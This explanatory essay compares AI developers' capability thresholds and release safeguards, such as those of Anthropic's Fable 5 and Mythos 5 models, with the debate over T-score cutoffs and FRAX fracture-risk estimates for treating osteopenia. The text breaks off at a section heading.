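# When to trigger AI safeguards: capability thresholds, risk estimates and the osteopenia treatment debate

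## A cutoff on a score, or an estimate of harm

Doctors who treat thinning bones and companies that build the most capable AI models both have to decide when to begin a precaution that has drawbacks of its own. In bone medicine, the precaution is usually a drug and the harm is a fracture. For an AI developer, the precaution is a safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the chance of harm from a model, and the harm might be a cyberattack or a weapon made with the model's help. Either group can act when a measurement passes a cutoff fixed in advance, or it can estimate how likely and how bad the harm is and act when the estimate is high enough to justify the drawbacks. Bone specialists have argued over this choice since a working group of the World Health Organization (WHO) set its cutoff for osteoporosis in 1994. AI developers came to it much later, and Anthropic, the US company that makes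 the Claude models, issued the first version of its safety policy in September 2023.

Two white South African women, aged 50 and 80, could both have a T-score of −2.5 (a measure of bone density relative to that of young adults) and no other known risk factor for fracture. In *FRAX-based fracture probabilities in South Africa*, Johansson, Dela and colleagues (2021) calculated that women like the younger one have a 2.8% chance of a major osteoporotic fracture (a break of the hip, spine, forearm or upper arm) within ten years, while women like the older one have a 12% chance. A doctor who went by the T-score alone would have to treat both women or neither.

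In June 2026 Anthropic released one AI model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers screen each request and pass those they flag in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to the company's next most capable model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity blocks. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept the split for its next versions in September.

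A test of what the underlying model can do would give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same score. But the expected harm from each also depends on who uses it and what it will help them do, and it is not obvious which is more dangerous. Fable 5 reaches far more people, some of whom will want to misuse it, while Mythos 5 will help its few users with tasks that Fable 5 refuses. Should a doctor or developer act on the score alone?

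### What a bone scan measures

Bone mineral density is the amount of mineral in a scanned stretch of bone divided by the area of the scan, in grams per square centimetre. The usual instrument is an X-ray scanner that works at two energies (dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry, or DXA). Machines from different manufacturers have different calibrations, and the spine and the hip have different normal values, so doctors convert the raw figure into a T-score:

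T-score = (the person's bone density − the average for young adults) ÷ the standard deviation among young adults

A T-score of 0 is the young adult average, and −2.5 is two and a half standard deviations below it. The standard deviation measures how much young adults differ from one another. *Updates on the Role of DXA in the Evaluation and Monitoring* (Anupama, Lim and Bolster, 2025) explains that the reference group consists of white women aged 20 to 29, and the specialists' international society recommends using that group as the reference for everyone, including men.

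On the WHO's scale, a T-score above −1 is normal. A score between −1 and −2.5 indicates osteopenia, which many doctors prefer to call low bone mass, and a score of −2.5 or lower indicates osteoporosis. The working group chose −2.5 partly because about as many older women scored at or below it as would eventually break a bone. Neither condition causes symptoms by itself. Doctors want to prevent fragility fractures, which are breaks that follow little or no trauma, most often in the spine, hip or wrist.

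*What is osteopenia, and what should be done about it?* (Watts, 2006) cited a pooled analysis of 11 studies and more than 2,000 fractures in which the risk of fracture roughly doubled with each standard deviation of lost bone density, with no jump at a T-score of −2.5 or anywhere else. Watts described five women with the same diagnosis of osteopenia. One was a 35-year-old with a T-score of −1.1 who had taken up marathon training and cracked bones in her foot. She needed no drug, since the cause was almost certainly mechanical. Another was 76, had a T-score of −2.3 and had lost three and a half inches of height, which suggested she might already have spinal fractures. She was a definite candidate for treatment if X-rays confirmed them, and perhaps even if they did not. Watts wanted doctors to stop using the word osteopenia for the results of bone density tests. But he accepted −2.5 as a point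 for starting treatment in women without other risk factors, because large studies had found a high risk of fracture below it and a clear benefit from drugs.

The problem with the cutoff is that many fractures occur in women who don't meet it. Anupama and colleagues cite a study of 149,524 white postmenopausal women in which those with T-scores of −2.5 or lower had the highest fracture rate but accounted for only 18% of the osteoporotic fractures. Far more women have moderately low bone density than very low density, so they have more fractures in total even though each woman's risk is lower.

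### Absolute and relative risk

Much of the disagreement over osteopenia turns on two ways of expressing a risk. Absolute risk is the chance that a harm happens within a stated period. Relative risk is how many times likelier the harm is in one group than in another. The calculations by Johansson and colleagues for white South African women show how far the two can part:

| Age | Ten-year risk with a T-score of −2.5 | Ten-year risk with average density for that age | Relative risk |
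|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 2.0 |
| 60 | 5.0% | 3.0% | 1.7 |
| 70 | 7.9% | 6.0% | 1.3 |
| 80 | 12% | 12% | 1.0 |
| 90 | 14% | 20% | 0.7 |

A T-score of −2.5 doubles a 50-year-old woman's fracture risk compared with the average woman her age. It adds no risk at 80, because the average woman's bone density has fallen to about the same level by then, and at 90 it means her bones are denser than average for her age. A doctor who ranked these women by relative risk would therefore treat the youngest first.

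Suppose, for illustration, that a drug prevents a quarter of fractures at any age. Of 1,000 women like the 50-year-old, 28 would have a major fracture within ten years without the drug, and it would prevent this in 7 of them. Of 1,000 women like the 80-year-old, 120 would have a fracture, and the drug would prevent this in 30. At the same price and with the same side effects, the drug helps more than four times as many women in the older group, even though their T-score does not raise their relative risk.

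Bone density still affects risk. *Osteopenia* (2006) compares a 50-year-old woman with a T-score of −3, which would alarm most clinicians, and an 80-year-old woman with a T-score of −1, which many would consider excellent for her age. It reports that the two have the same absolute risk. Their scores differ by two standard deviations, each of which about doubles risk, so the younger woman's thinner bones multiply her risk by about four. The 30-year age difference must then multiply the older woman's risk by about four as well, which is close to the ratio between 12% and 2.8% in the South African figures. A T-score also leaves out factors other than age. Among 65-year-old South African women with a T-score of −2.5, Johansson and colleagues found ten-year risks ranging from 3.3% for Black women to 9.2% for Indian women.

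### What an AI safety framework contains

Frontier models are the most capable AI models of their day. A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer sets out the severe harms it worries about, the model abilities that could lead to them, and what it will do if a model has those abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, is one example.

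Most such frameworks centre on the capability threshold, a level of ability, set in advance, at which the developer says stronger safeguards or further assessment are needed. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for this threshold include classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, continual attempts by testers to get round the blocks, and security controls against theft of the model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model outside the developer's control.

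A developer separately chooses a model's release condition, meaning who can use the model and how. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, open it to vetted users, offer it to the public through a service it controls, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model under two release conditions, with different safeguards.

In this scheme a capability result serves as the T-score, though it is a much less precise measurement. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has passed a threshold. It is also often unclear what is being tested. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for not specifying whether they refer to a model's raw ability or to its ability in particular circumstances, such as when a novice or an expert attacker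 uses it. Fable 5, for example, made no progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking when its classifiers were set to block and nobody tried to evade them. The company says the same model has the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world when the blocks are lifted. A developer that wrote only "if the model can do this, act" would have to say which of those two results counted.

Some terms also have different meanings in the two fields. Anthropic's policy uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk that remains once the company's safeguards are in place. The medical term is narrower and means the chance of an event over a stated number of years.

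### The two rules

In their simplest form the two rules are these:

- If the score passes X, act.
- If the estimated harm passes Y, act.

A rule based on a score and a rule based on an estimate of harm both need a cutoff, so anyone who switches from the first to the second still has to defend where they draw the line. The difference is in what they measure. A score describes a bone or a model, while an estimate of harm also includes other factors that affect the outcome, such as a woman's age and earlier fractures, or a model's users, its safeguards and the damage an attack would do.

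A score cutoff is attractive because people can apply it. Johansson and colleagues think a fixed T-score cutoff targets treatment badly, but they grant that it is simple and universal. Estimates of harm take more work and leave more room for dispute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that risk models covering every scenario are extremely difficult to develop, and that developers commonly use capability as a stand-in for risk.

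A cutoff on a score can reasonably replace an estimate of harm when the other causes of harm vary little from case to case, or rise and fall with the score. It then leads to similar decisions with less work. The cutoff fails when another cause of harm varies a great deal among cases with the same score, as age does among women with a T-score of −2.5. Capability thresholds could fail in the same way if release conditions and safeguards vary enough between AI models. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about AI models, because evidence about bone treatment can't settle it.

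A rule based on estimated harm can also lead to poor decisions. *Male osteoporosis*, a 2026 review, warns that using the same fracture-probability threshold at every age risks undertreating younger people and overtreating older ones.

*Screening for osteoporosis*, a review of clinical guidelines, found that some used the T-score, some used a fixed probability of fracture, some combined the two, and some used a probability threshold that changed with age. The American recommendation combines the two. Doctors should offer a drug to anyone with a T-score of −2.5 or lower, and to a person with osteopenia if FRAX, a calculator that estimates ten-year fracture risk from age, earlier fractures and other factors, gives at least a 20% chance of a major fracture or a 3% chance of a broken hip. As a result, a woman with a T-score of −2.4 must reach one of those probabilities to qualify, while a woman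 at −2.5 qualifies even if her risk is as low as that of the 50-year-old in South Africa.

British practice relies more on estimated harm. Under *The 2024 UK clinical guideline for the prevention and treatment of osteoporosis*, doctors offer treatment to patients whose probability of fracture is above a set level, and use bone scans to refine that estimate. The Austrian bone society's 2024 guideline, *Osteoporosis*, keeps a T-score of −2.5 for diagnosis but strongly recommends against using it as the cutoff for treatment.

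AI frameworks also combine the two rules, though less visibly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's framework, in which capability thresholds mark the abilities that would bring "a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm". Harm counts as severe in that framework if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The cutoff is therefore based on a judgement about harm, but the evaluation gave OpenAI only partial credit because the framework does not explicitly link its thresholds to that level of harm.

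Anthropic instead recommends that any developer whose model crosses a capability threshold be required to argue, with evidence, that the model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Crossing the threshold prompts an inquiry that the risk estimate is meant to settle, much as an American doctor turns to FRAX after a scan in the osteopenic range. Anthropic does not promise to follow these industry-wide recommendations if its competitors don't.

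*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) gives the fullest treatment of this choice for AI. It describes a harm rule as a loop in which a company estimates the risk, adds safety measures if the estimate is above the threshold, and estimates again. As an example, it suggests a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. The paper argues that such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. For now, it recommends that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those capability thresholds.

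That paper is also the nearest thing to a precedent for comparing osteopenia with AI thresholds. Searches turn up no earlier work that makes the comparison, so each step of it needs an argument. One weakness is that Johansson and colleagues could base their estimates on a year of hip fractures counted in 94 hospitals, while no AI developer has a similar record of the catastrophes its framework is meant to prevent.

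## Setting a cutoff on bone density

Until the early 1990s, doctors usually diagnosed osteoporosis after a patient had broken a bone. Scanners then let doctors find thin bones earlier, but specialists disagreed about where to set the cutoff. The WHO working group met in Rome from 22 to 25 June 1992 to decide on one, and WHO published the result in *Assessment of fracture risk and its application to screening for postmenopausal osteoporosis* (1994). Kanis, the British bone specialist who chaired the meeting, published a synopsis under the same title.

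### How the working group chose −1 and −2.5

The group wanted a cutoff that countries could use to count their cases. According to Miller (2006), in *Guidelines for the diagnosis of osteoporosis*, its members hoped to warn governments how much fractures could cost them. They also wanted doctors to be able to diagnose osteoporosis before the first fracture, since one fracture makes another much more likely. They chose a T-score of −2.5 because about 30% of white women past the menopause scored that low or lower at the hip, spine or forearm, and about 30% would break a bone at one of those sites during the rest of their lives. At the hip alone, both figures were about 16%. Another reason, given by Kanis and Glüer (2000) in *An Update on the Diagnosis and Assessment of Osteoporosis with Densitometry*, is that fewer than 1% of healthy young women score that low, so osteoporosis would be rare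 before the menopause.

The match was less close than it sounds, because Kanis's synopsis estimates the lifetime risk of such fractures at the menopause as "at least 30% and probably closer to 40%". Two groups of the same size can also contain different women, so although the cutoff gave a sensible count of cases, it did not identify the women who would go on to have fractures.

Anna Tosteson, a professor of medicine at Dartmouth who attended the meeting, described the final decision in NPR's *How A Bone Disease Grew To Fit The Prescription*. After two or three days of argument in a hot room, someone stood up and drew a line on a graph. The experts then needed a name for women whose bone density was just on the healthy side of the line. They chose osteopenia without much deliberation, thinking the category might help public health researchers.

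The category was much larger than the group had intended. In 2007, a later WHO scientific group reported that 16% of women would have osteopenia at age 50 if bone loss began at the menopause. But the hip starts to lose bone well before then, and in Sweden the actual figure was 36% at age 50 and 56% at age 70. The 2007 group kept the category for describing populations and wrote that osteopenia "should not be considered to be a disease category".

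The 1992 group wanted bone density to guide treatment. Miller says that the group never meant its definitions to serve as thresholds for treatment, and that is true of −2.5. Kanis's synopsis recommends a separate cutoff for treatment, at the lowest fifth of bone density, or a smaller share if doctors care only about hip fractures. The lowest fifth of women in their fifties would have included some with osteopenia, because fewer than 15% of white women of that age had a T-score of −2.5 or lower at any of the three sites.

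Many doctors and insurers used −2.5 instead, because a cutoff with the name of a disease attached was easier to bill for. The Seattle Times' *Disease expands through marriage of marketing and machines* (2005) reported that the new definition let doctors charge insurers for scans that insurance had not usually covered. Most scanners that American doctors bought in the following years printed a chart with normal scores in green, osteopenia in yellow and osteoporosis in red. Steven Cummings, a bone researcher in California, told NPR that this color-coded chart was the critical event in persuading people that osteopenia needed treatment.

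### How risk rises as density falls

Specialists call the increase in risk for each standard deviation of lost density the gradient of risk. The rule of thumb that risk doubles is a rough average, since the gradient depends on which bone the doctor scans and which fracture the doctor wants to predict. The 2007 WHO group put it at 2.6 for a hip scan used to predict hip fractures, and at about 1.5 for the common scans used to predict any osteoporotic fracture. For two women of the same age:

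relative risk = gradient ^ (difference in their scores, in standard deviations)

A woman at −2.6, who has osteoporosis, therefore has a risk of hip fracture about 21% higher (2.6 to the power 0.2) than a woman at −2.4, who has osteopenia. Her risk of any osteoporotic fracture is about 8% higher. Although a woman at −1.1 also has osteopenia, the woman at −2.4 has about three and a half times her risk of hip fracture, and so is much closer in risk to the woman with osteoporosis.

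The gradient also determines how useful a cutoff can be. Suppose doctors wanted to treat women whose risk was at least four times that of a woman with average density for her age. With a gradient of 2.6, a woman would qualify if her density was at least 1.45 standard deviations below that average, which is true of about 7% of women. With a gradient of 1.5, it would have to be at least 3.4 standard deviations below, which is true of only about 3 women in 10,000. A cutoff on a weak predictor therefore identifies almost nobody whose risk is clearly high. Bone density is a fairly strong predictor by medical standards. According to Kanis's synopsis, its gradient is somewhat steeper than those of cholesterol and blood pressure for heart disease.

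The effect of age in the South African figures also appears at a T-score of −1, the border between normal and osteopenic. A Swedish woman with that score has 0.8 times the average hip fracture risk for her age at 50, and 0.3 times at 70. Absolute risk at a given score rises with age partly because older people fall more often, and Miller notes that older bone breaks more easily than younger bone of the same density.

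### Measurement error near the cutoff

Bone scans are subject to two kinds of error. Precision error is the variation between repeated scans of the same person. According to Kanis's synopsis, it is 0.8% to 1.3% for X-ray scans of the spine in healthy people, and larger in people with osteoporosis. Accuracy error is the gap between the reading and the true amount of mineral. Kanis and Glüer put it at about 5% for the spine and hip, partly because the scanner has to assume where the body's fat lies. A second scan helps with precision error but does little about accuracy error, because the same machine is likely to misread the same body in the same way.

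Doctors who repeat a scan need to know whether a change is real. The least significant change is the smallest difference between two scans that random error would rarely produce:

least significant change = 2.77 × precision error

The 2.77 is 1.96 multiplied by the square root of 2. Random error stays within 1.96 standard deviations 95% of the time, and the square root of 2 accounts for error in both scans. With a precision error of 1.3%, the least significant change is 3.6% of the woman's bone density.

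To convert that to T-scores, suppose the standard deviation among young adults is 12% of their average density. A woman at −2.5 then has 70% of the young adult average, and a 3.6% change in her density moves her T-score by about 0.2. If her score falls from −2.4 at one visit to −2.6 at the next, her diagnosis changes from osteopenia to osteoporosis because of a difference barely large enough to detect.

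A single scan has only one error, so the margin is smaller, about 0.15, when a doctor compares it with a fixed cutoff. One woman's reading of −2.4 is consistent with anything from −2.25 to −2.55, and another's reading of −2.6 with anything from −2.45 to −2.75. Both ranges include the cutoff of −2.5, so the doctor can't be sure which side of it either woman is on. An accuracy error of 5% would add another 0.3 of uncertainty. A rule that gives a drug to one woman and nothing to the other treats them very differently for little reason.

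The choice of scan can matter even more. Kanis and Glüer list the average T-score of a 60-year-old woman as −2.5 by computed tomography of the spine, −1.3 by an ordinary X-ray scan of the spine, −0.9 at the hip and −0.7 by one ultrasound device at the heel. Depending on the scan, the same woman could be classed as having osteoporosis, osteopenia or normal bones. Some doctors scan both the hip and the spine and go by the lower score. The 2007 WHO group found that, in a population where a hip scan alone would find osteoporosis in 10% of people, this raised the share to 15.3% without predicting fractures any better. The group made a single site, the femoral neck at the top of the thigh bone, the standard for diagnosis.

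### Why most fractures occur above the cutoff

Even a perfect scan would leave many fractures on the wrong side of the line. Take an invented group of 1,000 women:

| Bone density | Women | Risk of fracture | Fractures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporosis | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| Osteopenia | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Normal | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 10.5% | 105 |

The women with osteoporosis have twice the fracture risk of those with osteopenia and four times the risk of those with normal density. Yet 65 of the 105 fractures, or 62%, happen to women above the cutoff, because there are four times as many women above it as below it. A drug that prevented every fracture in the women with osteoporosis would still leave those 65.

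The large study of white American women mentioned earlier found a more extreme version of this. *Bone mineral density thresholds for pharmacological intervention to prevent fractures* (2004) used data from the National Osteoporosis Risk Assessment, known as NORA. The women were 50 to 104 years old, with an average age of 64.5. Each had a scan of the heel, finger or forearm and reported any new fractures over the next 12 months. In that time 2,259 women had a fracture, and there were 393 hip fractures. Only 6.4% of the women in the study had a T-score of −2.5 or lower. Their chance of a fracture that year works out at about 4%, against 1.3% for everyone else, but 82% of the women who broke a bone were above the cutoff. (*Osteopenia* describes all of that 82% as osteopenic, but it includes women with normal density.)

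NORA probably overstates the share. The study used small scanners for the heel, finger and forearm, and some such devices give higher T-scores than hip or spine scans, which puts fewer women below the cutoff. It also counted only self-reported fractures within a single year. An Austrian guideline, *Diagnosis and treatment of osteoporosis in patients with chronic kidney disease*, says that about half of osteoporotic fractures occur above −2.5. Harvey, Al-Daghri and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and solutions for global access to osteoporosis management*, give the same proportion for hip fractures in women. Half is still a lot of fractures to miss, and the working group knew this when it set the cutoff. Kanis's synopsis warned that a substantial proportion of fractures would occur in women with higher bone density.

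### What moving the line did

One obvious response is to move the cutoff. The National Osteoporosis Foundation, a US charity, advised doctors to consider treatment at a T-score of −2, or at −1.5 for women with another risk factor. The NORA researchers compared that rule with the WHO's definition:

| Rule | Women who qualify | Osteoporotic fractures among them | Hip fractures among them |
|---|---|---|---|
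| T-score of −2.5 or lower | 6.4% | 18% | 26% |
| T-score of −2 or lower, or −1.5 or lower with a risk factor | 22.6% | 45% | 53% |

The looser rule covers three and a half times as many women and two and a half times as many fractures. The women it adds have a lower risk than those who already qualified, so doctors would have to treat more of them to prevent each fracture. More than half of osteoporotic fractures still occur in women who don't qualify.

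A 2007 study in *Health Affairs*, led by the Dartmouth internist Brooke Herndon, examined the national effect of the foundation's 2003 move to −2. According to Dartmouth Medicine, the number of women eligible for drugs rose from 6.4 million to 10.8 million among those aged 65 and over, and from 1.6 million to 4.0 million among those aged 50 to 64. Moving the T-score cutoff by half a point had made nearly 7 million more women eligible. The older group grew by about 70% and the younger group by 150%, although younger women have a lower absolute risk at any given score. Herndon said there was no evidence that treating more women would reduce the number of fractures.

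Medical panels have often moved cutoffs like this one without estimating how many people the change would affect. The Conversation's *How to rein in the widening disease definitions that label more healthy people as sick* describes a study of panels that had changed disease definitions. None of the panels that widened a definition had examined how many people the change would overdiagnose, and most of their members had financial ties to companies that stood to benefit.

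### The marketing dispute

Critics of the osteopenia label blame the drug industry for much of its spread. Alonso-Coello, López García-Franco and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Drugs for pre-osteoporosis* that some observers saw the promotion of osteoporosis as a classic case of disease mongering, in which a risk factor is treated as a disease so that companies can sell tests and drugs to fairly healthy people. Alonso-Coello and colleagues saw treating osteopenia as the next step, aimed at women who were "at risk of being at risk". They argued that supporters of treatment had overstated the drugs' benefits and played down their harms.

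Merck, the US company that makes the osteoporosis drug Fosamax, did a great deal to get women scanned. Fosamax sold poorly when it went on sale in 1995, because few women had a diagnosis and few doctors had a scanner. NPR reported that Merck set up a nonprofit called the Bone Measurement Institute, whose only employee was the marketing consultant Jeremy Allen. Merck paid manufacturers to develop small, cheap scanners, helped doctors lease them, and lobbied with others for a 1997 law under which Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays for bone scans. Medicare claims for these scans rose from 77,000 in 1994 to more than 1.5 million a year by 1999. In 1997 the US drug regulator approved a lower dose of Fosamax, intended for women with osteopenia, and told Merck to stop using an advertising phrase that implied every woman develops osteoporosis at the menopause.

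Merck's lawyer, Paul Strain, told NPR that developing diagnostic tests is a normal part of bringing out a drug, and that Fosamax prevents fractures in women with osteopenia by preserving their bone density. Allen pointed out that one in five elderly women who break a hip dies within a year, and considered the lack of scanners a public health crisis. A Merck spokesman told the Seattle Times that the company was following health organisations' advice when it focused on women over 50. Science-Based Medicine's *Osteoporosis drugs good medicine or big pharma scam* calls the cutoffs arbitrary and agrees that doctors and patients misread them, but says the drugs do reduce spinal fractures in people with osteoporosis.

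It is harder to show that drug companies chose the cutoff. They helped pay for the 1992 meeting, and Kanis's synopsis thanks the Rorer Foundation, Sandoz and SmithKline Beecham for their support, but not Merck. The group also had reasons for choosing −2.5 that were unrelated to drug sales, and its members told NPR that they had never imagined people would treat osteopenia as a disease. But Leo Lutwak, a scientist at the US drug regulator who attended the meeting, argued against creating the category because he feared that doctors would use it to label people as ill and give them the new drugs.

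Marketing can explain why so many women got a prescription, but evidence from drug trials is needed to determine how many benefited and how many were overtreated. Overtreatment means that the downsides of treatment outweighed the harm it prevented. Meanwhile, many women at high risk were getting no treatment. The Seattle Times described a Canadian study of 459 emergency patients over 60 who had chest X-rays. One in six had spinal fractures that pointed to osteoporosis, and in nearly half of those cases the radiologist missed the fractures or left them out of the report.

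### The case for a cutoff

A fixed cutoff has remained in use despite all this, partly because it is easy to apply. Two doctors reading the same scan report will reach the same diagnosis in a few seconds, without having to judge how often the patient falls or whether she is honest about her drinking. An insurer can check the decision, and a patient who qualifies is hard to turn away.

Harvey and colleagues, writing for the International Osteoporosis Foundation, credit the cutoff with much of the field's success. It lets researchers compare countries and decades. It also gave regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan a stable definition, which helped companies develop a wide range of drugs. Osteoarthritis and sarcopenia (the loss of muscle with age), they note, have no globally accepted diagnostic criteria for drug developers to use. These benefits depend on keeping the cutoff the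 same, and the 2007 WHO group objected to a cutoff of −2 because it would undermine the value of a single standard.

Even people who thought the T-score was flawed have defended it. At a 1999 hearing of the US drug regulator, experts agreed that doctors needed a better way to assess fracture risk and that some women were getting drugs they did not need. But Dennis Black, a statistician at the University of California, San Francisco, told the Seattle Times that without the T-score doctors would have nothing to guide them and the disease would go untreated.

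That argument is weaker where the cutoff keeps people from treatment. Harvey and colleagues report that some health systems pay for drugs only if a patient's T-score is −2.5 or lower, which excludes people whose risk is high for other reasons. Many countries have less than one scanner per million people, so patients there may be unable to get the T-score their insurer requires. Harvey and colleagues would keep −2.5 for diagnosis but not necessarily for treatment, and they want insurers to accept "high fracture risk" as a separate reason to pay. Doctors would then need a way to estimate a patient's risk.

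## Estimating fracture risk and choosing when to treat

FRAX, the calculator that American doctors use when a scan shows osteopenia, dates from 2008. Kanis and colleagues at the University of Sheffield built it from long-term studies that recorded which participants broke a bone, and it has become the most widely used tool of its kind. It estimates each patient's ten-year risk of a major osteoporotic fracture and of a hip fracture. It doesn't recommend whether to treat, so experts have to choose an action level, the risk at which treatment becomes worth its cost. American and British experts have chosen very different levels.

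### From risk factors to a probability

A doctor starts by entering the patient's age, sex, height and weight. *Role of Fracture Risk Assessment Tool and Bone Turnover Markers* lists the other inputs: an earlier fracture, a family history of hip fracture, smoking, alcohol, rheumatoid arthritis, other conditions that cause osteoporosis, and use of glucocorticoids (steroid drugs that weaken bone). Most of the answers are yes or no. Bone density at the femoral neck is optional, so a doctor without a scanner can still get an estimate.

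FRAX has separate models for fracture and death. Each produces a hazard, which is the rate at which an event happens among people who have not yet had it. A woman who dies in the third year cannot have a fracture later, so the probability of a fracture within ten years depends on both hazards, as *SCOPE 2021*, a survey of osteoporosis in Europe, explains.

The full algorithm remains unpublished, according to Reid and Bolland (2026), in *Management of postmenopausal osteoporosis*, but a simplified version shows how the hazards combine. If both stay constant:

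ten-year probability of fracture = f ÷ (f + d) × (1 − e^(−10 × (f + d)))

Here f is the yearly hazard of fracture and d is the yearly hazard of death. The part in the last brackets is the chance that the woman has a fracture or dies within ten years, and f ÷ (f + d) is the chance that the fracture comes first. With a fracture hazard of 2% a year, a woman's ten-year probability of fracture is 17% if her yearly hazard of death is 1%, but only 12% if it is 10%. In reality both hazards rise with age, which helps explain why the South African risks for a T-score of −2.5 rose only from 12% at age 80 to 14% at 90.

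The last step is to fit the model to a country, which requires local rates of hip fracture and death. *Epidemiology of hip fracture in Belarus* describes using newly collected hip fracture data to build a Belarusian version, when FRAX covered 63 countries. *A surrogate FRAX model for Nepal* compares its estimates with those for Indian people in Singapore. The estimates were very similar at age 50, but the Nepalese probabilities were lower at most older ages because more people in Nepal die before having a fracture.

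The Nepalese and Singaporean models still ranked people almost identically, with correlations above 0.995. Fitting FRAX to a country therefore changes the risk estimates much more than it changes the ranking. A doctor could use either model to find the tenth of her patients at highest risk, but to treat everyone whose risk is above 20% she would need the one fitted to her country.

### Women with similar T-scores

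The South African women in the earlier comparison differed only in age. A University of Washington teaching page gives examples of women who differ in other ways too, with hip fracture risks from a fracture risk calculator:

| Woman | T-score at the hip | Ten-year risk of hip fracture |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 68, no other risk factors | −2.0 | 1.7% |
| Aged 68, thin, smokes | −2.2 | 4.7% |
| Aged 67, healthy, no fractures | −2.8 | 4.6% |
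| Aged 72, has had a spinal fracture | −2.8 | 9.9% |

The two women at −2.8 have the same bone density, but the older one has more than twice the risk because of her age and spinal fracture. The smoker has osteopenia, yet her risk is about the same as that of the healthy 67-year-old with osteoporosis.

Reid and Bolland found an even wider spread among the women in their 2018 drug trial. All were over 65 and had osteopenia, but their estimated ten-year risks of a major fracture ranged from 4% to 50%. A doctor therefore can't learn much about what a woman needs from an osteopenia diagnosis alone.

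### How well FRAX predicts

A calculator can rank people well by risk and still give them the wrong probabilities. Researchers usually measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen woman who goes on to break a bone had a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen woman who does not. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

FRAX did poorly on this measure in a review by an American panel, *The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force* (2024). Among 64,739 younger participants in the Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, FRAX without bone density had an AUC for major fractures of 0.53 in Black women and 0.57 in Hispanic and white women. Its AUC for hip fractures in white women was 0.66. This was a hard test, since age is one of the strongest predictors of fracture and varies less within a group of younger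 women. But doctors also most need help deciding whom to scan in this younger group.

The US Preventive Services Task Force recommends scans for all women from the age of 65 and for younger women past the menopause who are at increased risk. It used to define increased risk as a FRAX result at least as high as that of an average 65-year-old white woman. The task force moved away from that definition in 2025 after considering evidence on how well FRAX predicts fractures (Lin, 2025, *What Is New in Osteoporosis Screening and Fracture Prevention?*).

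Bone density alone predicts fractures about as well as FRAX without a scan, according to *Intervention thresholds and strategy*, part of the guideline from Britain's National Osteoporosis Guideline Group (NOGG). Reid and Bolland cite a Canadian study in which adding bone density to FRAX made little difference.

Comparing a probability with an action level also requires the probability to be accurate. If FRAX gives a group of women a 10% risk, about 10 in every 100 should have a fracture within ten years. FRAX without bone density overestimated the risk of major fractures in some of the older women in the Women's Health Initiative. An error like that puts too many women above the action level, even though it leaves their ranking by risk unchanged.

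### What FRAX leaves out

Most fractures in older people follow a fall, but FRAX has no input for falls. According to Reid and Bolland, fracture risk is 40% to 50% higher in people with a history of falls. *Falls Predict Fractures Independently of FRAX Probability*, an analysis of older men in Hong Kong, Sweden and the United States, found that past falls help predict fractures even after accounting for FRAX probability.

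FRAX also treats some inputs too crudely. It records whether a patient takes glucocorticoids but not the dose, and whether they have had a fracture but not which bone or when. Timing matters because, according to NOGG, the risk of another fracture is highest straight after the first and falls over the next two years, without returning to normal.

The main revision so far is FRAXplus, which the International Osteoporosis Foundation (2023) announced as a parallel website with paid adjustments for recent fractures, falls and other factors. *Advancing fracture risk prediction* also lists adjustments for steroid dose, fracture site and the duration of type 2 diabetes, and notes that a free account allows five assessments. Each adjustment multiplies the original probability. If the multiplier for a patient's falls were 1.3, her FRAX probability of 16% would become about 21%, which is above the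 US treatment threshold.

Combining several adjustments is harder. In *Impact of FRAXplus adjustments vs FRAX on fracture risk classification*, researchers using a Swiss patient registry applied each multiplier separately and kept the highest result. The risk estimate for a woman with both a recent fracture and a recent fall therefore reflected only one of them. There is also little evidence so far on whether FRAXplus predicts fractures better than FRAX.

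### The dispute over race

The US version of FRAX gives different fracture probabilities to Black, Asian, Hispanic and white people who are otherwise alike, because recorded fracture rates differ between these groups. The American task force found little justification for this and recommended a single model that reflects the whole US population and includes social as well as clinical causes of risk.

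Kanis (2024), in *Race-specific FRAX models are evidence-based and support equitable care*, replied that a single model would discriminate unfairly against Black, Asian and Hispanic people, and called for separate models with newer data. Reid and Bolland also want to keep separate models. They warn that one average figure would lead doctors to treat some low-risk people for little benefit and leave some high-risk people untreated.

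The task force's AUC figures don't settle this because they measure how well FRAX ranks women within each group, while the race adjustment changes the estimated risk for the whole group. Whether that estimate is right depends on how many fractures each group has and whether the recorded differences will persist.

A race-neutral FRAX might have only a modest practical effect. ReachMD, a medical news service, reports estimates that among Americans over 65, eligibility for treatment would fall by 3 to 5 percentage points for white people and rise by 5 to 9 points for Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Many of these shifts shrink once doctors consider bone density and earlier hip or spine fractures, since either can qualify a patient without FRAX.

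### Garvan and QFracture

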